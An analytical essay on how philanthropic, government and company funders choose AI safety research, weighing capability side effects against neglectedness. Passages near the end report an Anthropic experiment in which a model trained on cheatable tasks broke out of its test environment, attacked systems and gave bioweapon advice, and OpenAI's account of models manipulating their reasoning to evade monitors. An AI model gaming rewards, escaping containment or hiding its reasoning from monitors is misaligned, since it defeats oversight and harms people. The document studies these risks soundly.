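Open Philanthropy's treatment of new architectures shows most clearly that it had concerns other than externalities. More transparent architectures, meaning models designed from the start to be easier to understand, were one of the three areas marked with a dagger. Open Philanthropy wrote that the topic's intellectual appeal had been out of proportion to its tractability, and that its staff might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. It did not cite externalities, although there were cases it could have used. *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, for example, describes a new language model that a test from interpretability research helped to shape. Open Philanthropy gave much the same explanation for its high bar on conceptual research as it did for new architectures.

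Applicants who still wanted to work on architectures had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, a very small open model. Open Philanthropy also preferred proposals that analyzed how much harder it would be to reach frontier capabilities with the new design than with the standard one. A proposal could meet all the published criteria even if its analysis found that the new design would make this easier.

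Reviewers may have considered capability gains even though the guide doesn't mention them, and may have rejected some proposals because of them. Christiano's argument against rejecting every project with capability side effects also applies here, since most grants under this call would have been small compared with what companies spend. Open Philanthropy's published criteria are consistent with his view, although it didn't say it agreed with him.

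### Funding harder tests of capability

While the technical call was open, Open Philanthropy also offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for better evaluations of what AI systems can do. This research was about capabilities, so its possible side effects were more obvious.

The case for these grants starts with the fact that companies and governments had begun to discuss commitments by developers to take precautions if their models reach a certain level of ability. Nobody can enforce such a commitment without a reliable test, and Open Philanthropy argued that the existing tests were too easy and quickly becoming obsolete. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 56% for the best previous model and 69.7% for experts with PhDs.

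Open Philanthropy also wanted tests that could "rule in" a danger, meaning that passing them would be strong evidence of it. If a model fails an easy hacking test, evaluators can be fairly sure that it isn't a dangerous hacker, but they learn little if it passes, because many harmless models would pass too. A test that rules in the danger has to include the hardest steps of a real attack. Open Philanthropy thought this would probably require tasks that take the world's best human experts days or longer.

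Scores on such tests will rise with general capability if the designers succeed. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy opened a predecessor to this call that made this one of its main criteria. It preferred tests whose scores would rise fairly steadily as models and agents improved, to give people warning before a dangerous ability arrived. Like Cybench, such a test passes Ren and colleagues' rule only if a low score counts as safe.

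The main objection to hard benchmarks is that developers will use them as targets. In 2023, Open Philanthropy called it plausible that such benchmarks might speed up "extremely powerful and dangerous AI", but judged that the benefits outweighed these risks, which it considered real. When it asked for interpretability benchmarks in its 2025 technical call, it treated targets as a good thing, citing capability benchmarks as a model because they had helped capability researchers by "establishing clear targets".

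Some of Open Philanthropy's preferences reduce the danger that companies will train models to do well on the tests it funds. It favoured tests of specific harmful skills, such as hacking, over tests of general ones, such as programming. Its stated reason was that specific tests measure the threat more accurately, but companies also have less commercial reason to train a model to carry out an entire cyberattack than to train it to write software.

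That protection doesn't extend to automated AI research, which was first on Open Philanthropy's list of abilities to test. The funder wanted to know when AI systems could do the work of leading AI researchers, because progress might then outpace society's ability to adapt. In a footnote, it observed that developers have strong economic incentives to improve this ability. With a good test, they could see which training methods were working.

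The features that make a test informative can also make it useful for training. Open Philanthropy preferred tasks with fine-grained scores and opportunities for feedback, for example from automatic graders. Developers need much the same things to train an agent by trial and error. Keeping some test questions private stops developers from training on them, but not from building similar ones.

Open Philanthropy's precautions against this were limited. In 2023, it excluded proposals mainly about designing better agents, though it accepted that grantees might improve their agents incidentally while trying out a new benchmark. This exclusion came closer than anything else in these calls to a rule against capability externalities. It may not have been intended as one, since the same list excluded tests of whether agents refuse harmful requests, and most of the list just kept applicants on topic.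 In 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for guidance on how to publish results without turning dangerous capabilities into "optimization targets", but it did not require the people who built the tests to follow any such guidance.

When Open Philanthropy announced the 2025 call, a commenter disputed its benefits. He dismissed company safety frameworks as safetywashing and said that nobody could draw a conclusion relevant to any decision from results on tests like Cybench. Someone on the funder's side replied that companies weren't the main audience for the results, and that voluntary frameworks shouldn't govern these decisions in the long run. The respondent considered Cybench a useful if imperfect guide to hacking ability and said that such tests already informed proposals for regulation, but accepted that tests would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on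 them.

The two objections are more serious together. A good test can lower risk enough to offset some acceleration if governments and companies act on the results. If they ignore the results, the test still gives developers a target but provides little safety. A funder therefore has to predict how governments will behave as well as whether the test will be good.

### The 2021 call and the calls of 2026

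Open Philanthropy had used a form of capability correlation several years earlier, in 2021, when it invited proposals of up to $1 million for alignment research on deep learning systems. In their account of the call's motivations, Beckstead and Bergal described a failure they called competent misgeneralisation, in which a system behaves well in training but, in a new situation, keeps its abilities and pursues the wrong objective. Open Philanthropy later drew the same distinction between losing a skill and misusing it in its criterion on competent violations.

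The detailed guidance on measuring risks set a more demanding condition for applicants who wanted to study a failure outside the listed topics. They had to argue or demonstrate that the failure would get worse as systems became more capable. According to the guidance, larger models generally coped better with unfamiliar data, and it called for tests that went beyond the training data or on which larger models did worse. This condition came almost three years before *Safetywashing*. It was stricter than the 2025 criterion in one respect, because each applicant had to make the case for a particular failure, whereas in 2025 the funder assumed that all incompetent failures would fade.

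The rest of the 2021 call would have worried Hendrycks and Mazeika, because Open Philanthropy wanted better techniques for training models on human feedback, especially for tasks that are otherwise difficult to train for. It also wanted truthful and honest systems that perform well on standard benchmarks. Beckstead and Bergal's introduction has no rule against advancing capabilities. According to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), the successful applicants received $16.6 million.

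By 2025, Open Philanthropy no longer had a research area devoted to improving human feedback. The nearest one was mainly about how models learn to exploit human raters' mistakes. Companies had adopted RLHF in the meantime, so a funder concerned with neglectedness would have made this change. But Open Philanthropy didn't explain it, and it may instead reflect a change in its evaluators' interests.

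The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, doesn't appear to have issued another general call for technical safety research by October 2026, but it has run calls on neighbouring subjects. It accepted proposals on AI governance until January 2026. Another call, for ways to use AI to improve forecasting and reasoning, closed in February. Hendrycks and Woodside had conditionally recommended work on forecasting aids. Later in February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its forecasting fund, though it would still evaluate the proposals it had received.

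Coefficient Giving excluded the development of AI tools from a global health call with a budget of $10 million to $30 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes it as a call for research, policy and similar work to help people benefit from advances in AI, and not for new models or applications aimed at specific health outcomes. The exclusion would make sense if the funder wanted to support neglected work, because technology companies already build such tools. However, the call concerns health and wellbeing, particularly in poorer countries, so it is weak evidence of how the funder chooses safety research.

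Neglectedness is a more formal criterion for the grants that Coefficient Giving seeks out itself. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, an undated description of a training placement with the funder's technical safety team, trainees assess possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and try to interest potential grantees in "important neglected work". Capability externality isn't a separate criterion, though an assessor could count it against a project's importance.

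The table below sorts the main clauses by the test each applies. "None" means that the funder's rule or stated reason doesn't involve correlation, externality or neglectedness.

| Call | Clause | Test applied | What it would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation, 2023 | No safety gains that come mainly from better standard performance | Correlation (externality, according to the announcement) | A more accurate classifier presented as a safer one |
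| National Science Foundation, 2023 | No defence against adversaries | None | Protecting agents from attackers |
| Open Philanthropy, alignment, 2021 | Failures outside the listed topics must get worse with capability | Correlation | Errors that larger models make less often |
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks, 2023 | No projects mainly about better agent designs | Possibly externality | A new way for agents to plan or use tools |
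| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | Competent violations only, in one area | Correlation | An agent that deletes files because it confused two folders |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | Written reasoning beyond the commercial frontier | Neglectedness | Methods that companies already have reason to develop |
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety, 2025 | High bar for transparent architectures | None (tractability and reviewers' expertise) | Nothing outright, but probably most proposals |
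| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations, 2025 | Specific dangerous abilities preferred to general ones | None (accuracy of measurement) | Nothing outright, but a general programming test would do badly |

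## Schmidt Sciences and public funders: supporting what companies neglect

Open Philanthropy asked applicants to go "beyond the commercial frontier" in one of its 21 research areas. Schmidt Sciences applies similar reasoning to its whole AI safety programme. Its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, notes that AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models. But companies often have less reason to pay for basic safety science than for better products, especially when the science's benefits are far off or spread across many people. Schmidt Sciences therefore treats this science as a global public good.

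Suppose a better test for deceptive models would cost $1 million to develop and would save each of ten AI companies $300,000. The test is worth $3 million in total, but no single company gains enough to pay for it alone. A coding assistant that costs $1 million and earns its maker $2 million is worth less overall, yet the company will build it without outside funding. A philanthropist who wants to fund work that wouldn't otherwise happen should therefore pay for the test.

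A funder who looks for work that companies neglect can reach the opposite verdict from one who tries to avoid speeding up capabilities. A filter that stops dangerous requests from reaching a chatbot doesn't make the chatbot more capable, so it would pass Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard, but companies already build such filters to protect their products. A theory of why neural networks learn one solution rather than another might help engineers train better models, so it could fail that standard. Rivals could use the theory as soon as someone published it, so each company has less reason to pay for it.

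In its 2026 research agenda, Schmidt Sciences excluded model safeguards, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and prioritized the question of how architecture, data and scale shape what a model learns. It didn't say why it excluded safeguards, but caution about capabilities doesn't easily explain the decision.

### Schmidt Sciences from 2024 to 2026

The reasoning about markets was less visible at first. Schmidt Sciences' *SAFE-AI* (2024), a draft research agenda, was mostly about testing. New models kept outgrowing benchmarks, so Schmidt Sciences wanted principles for designing tests that would stay useful as the technology changed.

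Schmidt Sciences excluded red-teaming, in which people or programs attack a model to find its weaknesses, because it considered this good engineering rather than basic science. It excluded formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification, partly because it doubted that anyone could yet prove the important safety properties of large language models, and partly because the British funding agency ARIA already planned to fund such work. The second reason is an argument from neglectedness, though it concerns work supported by another funder rather than by a company.

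Schmidt Sciences also declined for now to fund either new methods of making models safer, such as adversarial training, or research on catastrophic risks, such as chemical and biological weapons. The agenda does not cover whether the research it invites might advance capabilities.

One part of the agenda fits poorly with the later argument about markets. Schmidt Sciences planned to fund tests of the weaknesses, including poor accuracy and reliability, that kept language models out of industries such as education and health care. But a company that hopes to sell to hospitals already has a strong commercial reason to measure accuracy. A hospital may still want an independent test, but that would be true even if every company ran excellent tests of its own.

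In March 2025, Schmidt Sciences' *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025) called for quick projects on the new ways models might fail when they use extra computing power to reason before answering. Companies had just released several such models. The call also invited researchers to use the extra reasoning to make models safer. A method that gets a model to check its plans for harm might also get it to check them for mistakes, and companies would pay for that. Schmidt Sciences set no limit on such gains in capability. Its published criteria included a project's novelty and its likelihood of making a real difference to safety, but not what companies would do without the grant.

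The 2026 agenda has three aims: to explain and forecast misalignment, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new situations, and to find ways to oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact in large numbers. The second aim brings back the development of safety methods, which the 2024 agenda had postponed.

Schmidt Sciences judged proposals under this agenda on fit, rigour, impact, feasibility, expertise and cost. To show impact, applicants needed a plausible argument that their work would reduce risks from frontier AI. Neither these criteria nor Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) mentions side effects on capabilities. A few practical rules still reflect the market argument. For-profit companies can join a project but can't lead one. Product engineering aimed at immediate applications is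 out of scope, as are general capability tests with no clear link to safety or to a decision that depends on the result.

The agenda does treat capability correlation as a research topic. Its questions include how risky properties change with a model's size and computing power, whether the concepts a network uses for safety are separate from its capabilities, and whether a model that understands the world better is more robust or mainly better at getting around constraints. Good answers would help any funder decide which problems to leave for scaling to solve.

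Schmidt Sciences also asks whether models can learn from partial supervision of their reasoning as well as from their answers, which could easily lead to a capability gain. It suggests bridging the gap between ordinary supervised learning and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Companies use this kind of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, so they would probably use a good answer to train better ones. The question belongs in a safety agenda because supervisors will often be able to check only part of a powerful model's work. But applicants didn't have to weigh the safety benefit against the risk of speeding up capabilities.

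The interpretability pilot, which ran alongside this call, had tighter limits. According to *New RFP on Interpretability from Schmidt Sciences*, the funder wanted ways to detect when a model says one thing while internally representing another as true, and to steer it away from doing so. The funder excluded projects on "improving model reasoning accuracy or quality" and on capability elicitation (getting a model to show its full abilities) unless they also measured the effect on deception. A year earlier, Open Philanthropy had made elicitation a favoured area.

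This exclusion keeps pure capability work out of the pilot, but Schmidt Sciences probably wrote it to keep applicants on the pilot's topic, deception. The same sentence also excludes adversarial robustness and forecasts of how models generalise, which are both safety subjects.

### The multi-agent call

Schmidt Sciences openly applied both tests in a 2026 funding call on the safety of large populations of AI agents that belong to different people and companies. It issued the call with the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation involving AI systems. The call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, predicts that market forces will deal with some of the problems and that others will "fall through the gaps". It excludes commercial product development because the money is for "work that markets would not otherwise do", but it welcomes open tools and basic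 research that might later have commercial uses.

A separate clause excludes "work aimed primarily at increasing the individual or collective capabilities of AI agents" without a clear safety motivation. Reviewers are to reject a project "regardless of framing" if its main contribution is a system that performs better and the safety analysis is an afterthought. The same text appears in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics*. Schmidt Sciences had paid for the SafeBench prizes, whose entrants were asked to separate safety from capabilities, but its own earlier agendas and calls had contained no such rule.

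The clause explicitly covers agents' general ability to cooperate. Hendrycks and Woodside had warned that research on cooperative AI might only produce agents that are better at games. Under the clause, a team couldn't get a grant just for training agents to bargain better. The team could get a grant for a method that stops groups of agents from colluding, even if the method also made them better bargainers, because the clause concerns a project's purpose and main contribution and doesn't limit side effects. The clause is therefore closer to the National Science Foundation's 2023 exclusion than to Hendrycks and Mazeika's stricter standard.

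Schmidt Sciences considers tractability as well as neglectedness, as its call's treatment of communication protocols shows. Companies are developing common protocols, such as A2A, through which their agents can deal with one another. Schmidt Sciences thinks these protocols tend to favour usefulness over security and will become hard to replace as more people adopt them. A researcher could design a secure rival, which few companies would want to do, but Schmidt Sciences considers this less tractable because a rival would have to displace an established protocol. It therefore prefers to fund people who test and strengthen the protocols already in use, which will also give the companies behind them some free security research.

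The table compares the five documents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is the source for the size of the multi-agent awards.

| Document | Size of award | Rule on capability gains | Rule on work that companies or others would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agenda, 2024 | Not stated | None | Leaves formal verification partly to ARIA |
| Inference-time computing, 2025 | Up to $500,000 | None | None |
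| Science of Trustworthy AI, 2026 | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and more | None, but excludes capability tests with no clear link to safety | Excludes near-term product engineering |
| Interpretability pilot, 2026 | $300,000 to $1 million | Excludes better reasoning and elicitation, unless the project also measures effects on deception | None |
| Multi-agent safety, 2026 | Up to $300,000, or $300,000 to $1 million | Excludes work aimed mainly at capabilities without a clear safety motivation | Excludes commercial products and judges proposals by what markets wouldn't do |

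### ARIA's cancelled machine-learning grant

ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Ammann, the director of its Safeguarded AI programme, wrote in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that an ARIA programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". ARIA has applied this test more drastically than the other funders, by cancelling the largest grant it had planned.

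The £59 million programme began with a plan for using powerful AI without having to trust it. Experts would work with AI assistants to build a mathematical model of a system, such as an electricity grid, and to specify what counts as safe. An advanced AI, kept isolated, would then design a controller for the grid and supply a proof that it met the specification. A simpler program would check the proof before anyone used the controller.

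ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) offered £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for this scheme. Up to five teams would first share £1 million to prepare bids over three and a half months. ARIA expected the work to advance capabilities, and warned that success would bring substantial risks of misuse. It kept its ambitions anyway, but required the winner to have exceptional security and a rigorous process for deciding what to release.

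ARIA also wanted bidders to separate their own contribution from what general progress would bring. They had to choose measures of success, establish a baseline with existing tools, and predict how the measures would change over two years, taking general improvements in AI into account. A reviewer could then calculate

added progress = forecast with the project − forecast from general AI progress alone

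Suppose existing tools can prove 30% of the safety claims in a test set, and a team promises that its £18 million project will raise this to 85% by the end of 2027. If ordinary models would reach 80% by then without the grant, the project would add only 5 percentage points rather than 55.

ARIA never chose a winner for the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, described telling colleagues shortly before applications closed that he would probably select none of the bidders. The agency's chief technology officer suggested stopping the competition at once. Dalrymple explained that a dedicated team now seemed much less valuable because "we now expect many of these capabilities to come online soon by default". Ammann's plan moves the £18 million into software tools for building and checking proofs.

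This is the clearest case of a funder withdrawing money because it expected better models to do the work. The evidence was suggestive but didn't bear directly on the cancelled research. Dalrymple cited the last four or five frontier models, which had all exceeded his expectations, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that estimates the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. Skill at long programming tasks probably helps with formal proofs, but it is weaker evidence that a model can describe an electricity grid accurately enough for a safety proof about the description to hold for the real grid.

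The forecast also does not address who would control the results. ARIA had wanted a nonprofit with strict rules to develop abilities that ARIA considered dangerous in the wrong hands. If companies develop the same abilities, they meet the technical goal, but nobody has to accept ARIA's conditions on security and release. ARIA later adjusted its plans to something like this outcome. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA says that progress had refuted its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. It dropped a planned round of grants for physical systems and moved the money toward cybersecurity, where it thought the need was most urgent.

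ARIA does not object to helping companies advance capabilities. Dalrymple said it would release its proof tools openly so that frontier companies could use them to improve their models' formal reasoning. A model that has to supply a proof gets feedback from a small, trusted checker, which would be harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case. Dalrymple thought everyone would gain, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

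This is a deliberate capability externality by Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard. It may still be worthwhile, because proofs make an AI system's work easier for people to check. But a neglectedness test can't show whether the extra reasoning ability does more harm than the proofs prevent. The funder would have to estimate separately how much the work accelerates capabilities, as Christiano and his critics tried to do for RLHF.

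Ammann expects to keep revising what counts as ambitious as models improve. The programme makes that easier because ARIA now accepts cybersecurity proposals continuously, reviews them every quarter and asks teams to work in eight-week cycles. When companies overtake a project, ARIA can find out within months instead of at the end of a two-year grant.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) created the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund alignment research around the world. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals, neither of which limits capability gains: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them.

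*The Alignment Project Research Agenda* explains the institute's choice of subjects to forum readers by describing the programme as focused on areas "that we think the AI safety community currently underrates". Companies may still be working on areas that researchers neglect, and UK AISI advised applicants to consult the research lists of Google DeepMind and Anthropic for ideas. Schmidt Sciences might ask why a company doesn't fund the research on its own list. UK AISI could answer that a list of open problems usually contains more than the company's staff can attempt.

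UK AISI was also more open to businesses. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* made for-profit organisations eligible, and private investors in the coalition offered capital for commercial alignment products. A grant to a product's developers is harder to justify if investors expect the product to make money, though a small grant might pay for the first evidence that persuades an investor.

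UK AISI said that the level of detail in its priority list partly reflects what its staff and collaborators already knew, and told applicants not to read the detail as a ranking. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the forum post that launched the fund, acknowledged that many of the alignment questions were about scalable oversight and debate. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. Ren and colleagues suspected that many oversight methods were capability research under another name, so a funder worried about externalities would have examined this part of the list most closely.

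In Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Irving justified the fund by saying that progress on alignment was "not happening fast enough relative to the rapid pace of AI development". On this view, a funder can accept some acceleration of AI development if alignment gains more.

By February 2026, the fund had grown from £15 million to more than £27 million. It made its first awards that month, to 60 projects in eight countries, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million that averaged about £450,000. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said there would be a second round that summer. UK AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. Other funders who had left these subjects to the British government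 would have had to revise their plans, as Schmidt Sciences would have if ARIA had dropped formal verification.

### Secret plans and unpromising areas

Funders can't see everything that companies are doing. A company may have ten people working on a problem and publish nothing, either because the results help it compete or because they would help attackers. Studies of what companies publish can reveal some gaps, but funders can't tell from them whether a company is ignoring a subject or keeping its work secret.

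An area may also be empty because good researchers looked at it and gave up. The two difficulties interact, as a simple estimate shows:

chance of making a difference = chance of success × chance that nobody else would do it in time

Suppose project A has a 40% chance of success and a 10% chance that companies would leave it undone, so its chance of making a difference is 4%. Project B has a 5% chance of success in an area that the funder is 90% sure companies will ignore, which gives 4.5%, so the funder narrowly prefers B. If a company has a secret team working in that area and the chance of neglect is really 60%, B falls to 3% and A was the better choice. A funder who looks for neglected work will often be comparing long shots like B, where a modest error about companies' plans can reverse the decision.

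Companies can help funders by saying what research they don't intend to do. OpenAI did this in general terms when it gave money to the Alignment Project. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* explains that companies are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but have no comparative advantage in many other kinds. It mentions conceptual and theoretical work, and the fund's subjects include complexity theory, game theory and cryptography. This guidance is useful, but a company may still work on a subject in which it has no advantage, so funders would learn much more from a list of the projects that a safety team had considered and turned down.

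Schmidt Sciences normally funds long projects one year at a time, which gives it a way to correct its mistakes. It says renewal depends on a project's progress toward its own goals. It could also ask each year whether a company had published or released something that made the project unnecessary. This would take little effort, though researchers who have to hire staff would dislike the extra uncertainty.

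Duplicating a company's work can still be worthwhile. If a company solves a problem in secret, its competitors' models are no safer, and outsiders can't check the solution. A funder who wants a published result should count secret work as only a partial substitute. In project B's case, the true chance that nobody would *publish* the work might still be close to 90%.

The funders address the worry about unpromising areas more concretely. Schmidt Sciences treated interpretability as a pilot that might lead to a much larger investment, and asked applicants to outperform methods that don't look inside the model. It also welcomed results showing that these simpler methods consistently work better. Schmidt Sciences also plans a related competition in which one group will create models with deceptive behaviour and another will try to find it without knowing in advance what to look for. If interpretability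 tools can't find it, the funder will have some evidence that the area deserves less money.

OpenAI argues instead that outside research is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on the same assumptions as research inside companies. If today's main approach to alignment fails on more capable systems, it will probably fail for every company that relies on it. An approach with poor prospects may then be worth pursuing because it could succeed when the others don't. This justifies some long shots, but a funder still needs a reason to expect that a particular idea would work where the usual methods fail.

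### Money from AI companies

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services also back it. Schmidt Sciences has accepted help in the form of credits for its grantees. It offered its 2025 grantees credits for OpenAI's models through a partnership with the company, and its 2026 grantees credits from several frontier developers.

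OpenAI says that its contribution doesn't influence how the Alignment Project selects research, and that it funds more of the proposals that experts had already reviewed. The timing supports this, because UK AISI had published its research agenda and collected applications before OpenAI joined. The advisory board includes a Google DeepMind scientist, but most of its members work at universities and other independent organisations. None of this suggests that a company steered an award.

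The risk is greater for future rounds, when the institute will know which companies might contribute. It also depends on them for early access to their best models, which it needs for testing, its main job. Officials who wanted to stay on good terms with a company could, without being asked, avoid subjects it would find awkward. If the institute published its reasons for choosing each area before approaching companies for money, this avoidance would be easier to notice.

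Companies can also benefit without influencing which projects are chosen, because they can use published methods for free and may feel less pressure to fund the same work themselves. If a company responded to a £5 million public programme by cutting £5 million from its own alignment budget, the programme would have changed who paid and added little research. OpenAI's vice president of research, Mia Glaese, said that the company's contribution complements its internal work. The technology news site DIGIT wondered how seriously the companies and the government were taking the fund, since £27 million is tiny beside spending on AI development. Whether the money adds to companies' own efforts depends on how they choose and staff their safety research.

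## How frontier AI companies choose and staff their safety research

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, can't avoid capability externalities the way a charity can, by declining to fund a project, because advancing capabilities is most of what they do. Their managers still have to choose which safety work to do alongside this, and the leading companies have published some of their reasons.

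### The case for studying frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives four reasons why safety researchers need large models. The most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human ability. Some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Researchers also have to see how methods and safety properties change with scale before they can predict how later models will behave. If large models are very dangerous, people will need convincing evidence of it, which Anthropic expects to come only from experiments on large models. Anthropic added that outside access isn't enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning require researchers to develop models in-house.

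Anthropic acknowledged that research done for safety might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. It compromised by keeping most of its capability research unpublished and holding back Claude, first trained in spring 2022, until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

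The obvious objection is that if each year's dangers appear only in that year's models, a company can use this argument to justify every new model. In his notes on the essay, titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak complained that it never discusses incentives, although the company, its funders and its staff would all face strong pressure to accelerate. He also asked why other laboratories would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work.

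Anthropic's four reasons support working near the frontier, but they don't by themselves support advancing it, because a company could study dangerous behaviour in a model slightly weaker than its competitors' best. The argument is therefore more convincing for a particular experiment than for a whole company, because a reviewer can ask whether the experiment would have worked on an older or smaller model.

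An experiment in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) passes that test fairly well. Anthropic suspected that flawed training tasks were teaching its models to cheat. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which a model could earn rewards without doing the task. In simulations, the trained model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it would give advice on building bioweapons if that satisfied a grader. The model had misbehaved less before this training. Outsiders could have studied cheating in an open model, but they couldn't have learned how Anthropic's training environments affect its models.

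The experiment also went beyond Anthropic's 2023 plan, which was to train dangerous tendencies only into models too weak to do serious harm. Three years later, the company trained them into an Opus-class model, from the more capable end of its range. Another AI system simulated all the tools, so the model had no real computers to attack, but this meant the company was relying on containment rather than the model's weakness to prevent harm.

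### Safety methods that improve the product

Anthropic's 2023 essay sorts the company's research into three categories.

| Category | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Make models better at any sort of task | More efficient language models, better reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Alignment capabilities | Find new ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless | RLHF, debate, Constitutional AI (in which a model judges answers by written principles) |
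| Alignment science | Find out whether models are really aligned, and whether the training methods will work on later ones | Interpretability, red-teaming, tests written by language models |

Safety and capability overlap in the middle category. Anthropic gave three reasons for counting RLHF as safety research: its later methods, including Constitutional AI, depended on RLHF; more honest models can help with alignment research; and developers have a reason to invest in alignment if it makes models more valuable. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* likewise describes RLHF as a building block for more ambitious methods, but says it is not enough to align human-level AI.

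Anthropic divides its safety effort according to how hard alignment might be, not how much a project advances capabilities. If alignment is easy, its work on alignment capabilities may be the most useful. If alignment is hard, the company needs alignment science to find flaws in its training methods. If alignment is close to impossible, it needs alignment science to provide evidence for halting the development of advanced AI. This is a sensible way to prepare for several futures, but Anthropic gave no figures for the staff or computing power in each category, so outsiders can't check how it divides them.

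OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* calls safety and capabilities "correlated in many ways" and treats the division between them as a false dichotomy, but it also says that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. This is a weak constraint because a company can meet it while its capabilities advance faster than before. If a company makes 2 units of safety progress and 10 of capability progress in one year, then 6 and 20 in the next, the ratio rises from 0.2 to 0.3 even though capabilities are advancing twice as fast.

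Astral Codex Ten's blog response, *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compares the company to an oil producer that intends to keep pumping while promising to handle climate change superbly at some indefinite date. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because OpenAI learns about model behaviour by building models, while an oil producer doesn't learn how to prevent climate change by selling oil. But it does capture a gap in OpenAI's plan, which doesn't state what would make the company stop.

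OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, links safety and capability more closely. OpenAI looks for safety methods that work better as models become more capable, and wants to learn how to optimise both "under a unified objective". This fits Ren and colleagues' advice if OpenAI finds ways to improve safety properties that don't otherwise improve with scale, but not if it only picks properties that were already improving.

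OpenAI's main method for checking its reasoning models is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. The method became useful because OpenAI had built models that reason in text. The company then tried not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that models would have no direct incentive to disguise it. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, cites this method and RLHF as evidence that progress on alignment has been "very intertwined with general AI progress".

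Pachocki now reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring models' written reasoning. Models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and much smarter without writing any. A gain in capability made this safety method possible, but further gains are making it less reliable. Someone who had measured only the first few reasoning models could have concluded that scaling would solve the problem.

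### What Google DeepMind leaves to better models

Google DeepMind comes closest to using capability correlation to decide what to leave out of its safety research. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend, whereas a system that makes a mistake doesn't know its action will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

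This is nearly the distinction that Open Philanthropy drew in the same year between competent and incompetent failures, but Shah and colleagues reason more cautiously. They put "improving AI capabilities" first among four remedies for mistakes. The others are to keep AI out of situations with extreme stakes, verify that its actions are safe, and deploy it in stages. They set mistakes aside mainly because ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. Their argument therefore depends on companies using the other three remedies as well as on scaling.

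Capability also affects which remedies they favour. To address misalignment, they particularly emphasise monitoring, because monitors should improve as AI does. They think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they mostly choose methods that engineers can add to current model development. Approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees may not be ready in time. This preference is reasonable on that timetable, but it favours research that resembles ordinary product development and leaves slower work to others.

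The company's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team spent a year turning away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI go well and that suit its skills, and measures progress on proxy tasks (tests that stand in for the real goal). In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supported the change with an example from Anthropic. When researchers there wanted to study a Claude model's awareness that it was being tested, a simple technique that adjusts the model's internal activity worked better than more complex ones.

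None of the three principles concerns side effects on capabilities. The team changed course because it wanted evidence that its tools worked. Tools that work could still advance capabilities as a side effect, depending on the proxy task. Detecting when a model suspects it is being tested has little obvious commercial value, but locating the cause of wrong answers has a good deal.

### The Superalignment team's computing power

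Staff and computing power are better evidence of a company's priorities than its essays. OpenAI made the most specific promise of such resources in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) announced a team, led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike, that was to solve the alignment of superintelligent systems within four years. OpenAI would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

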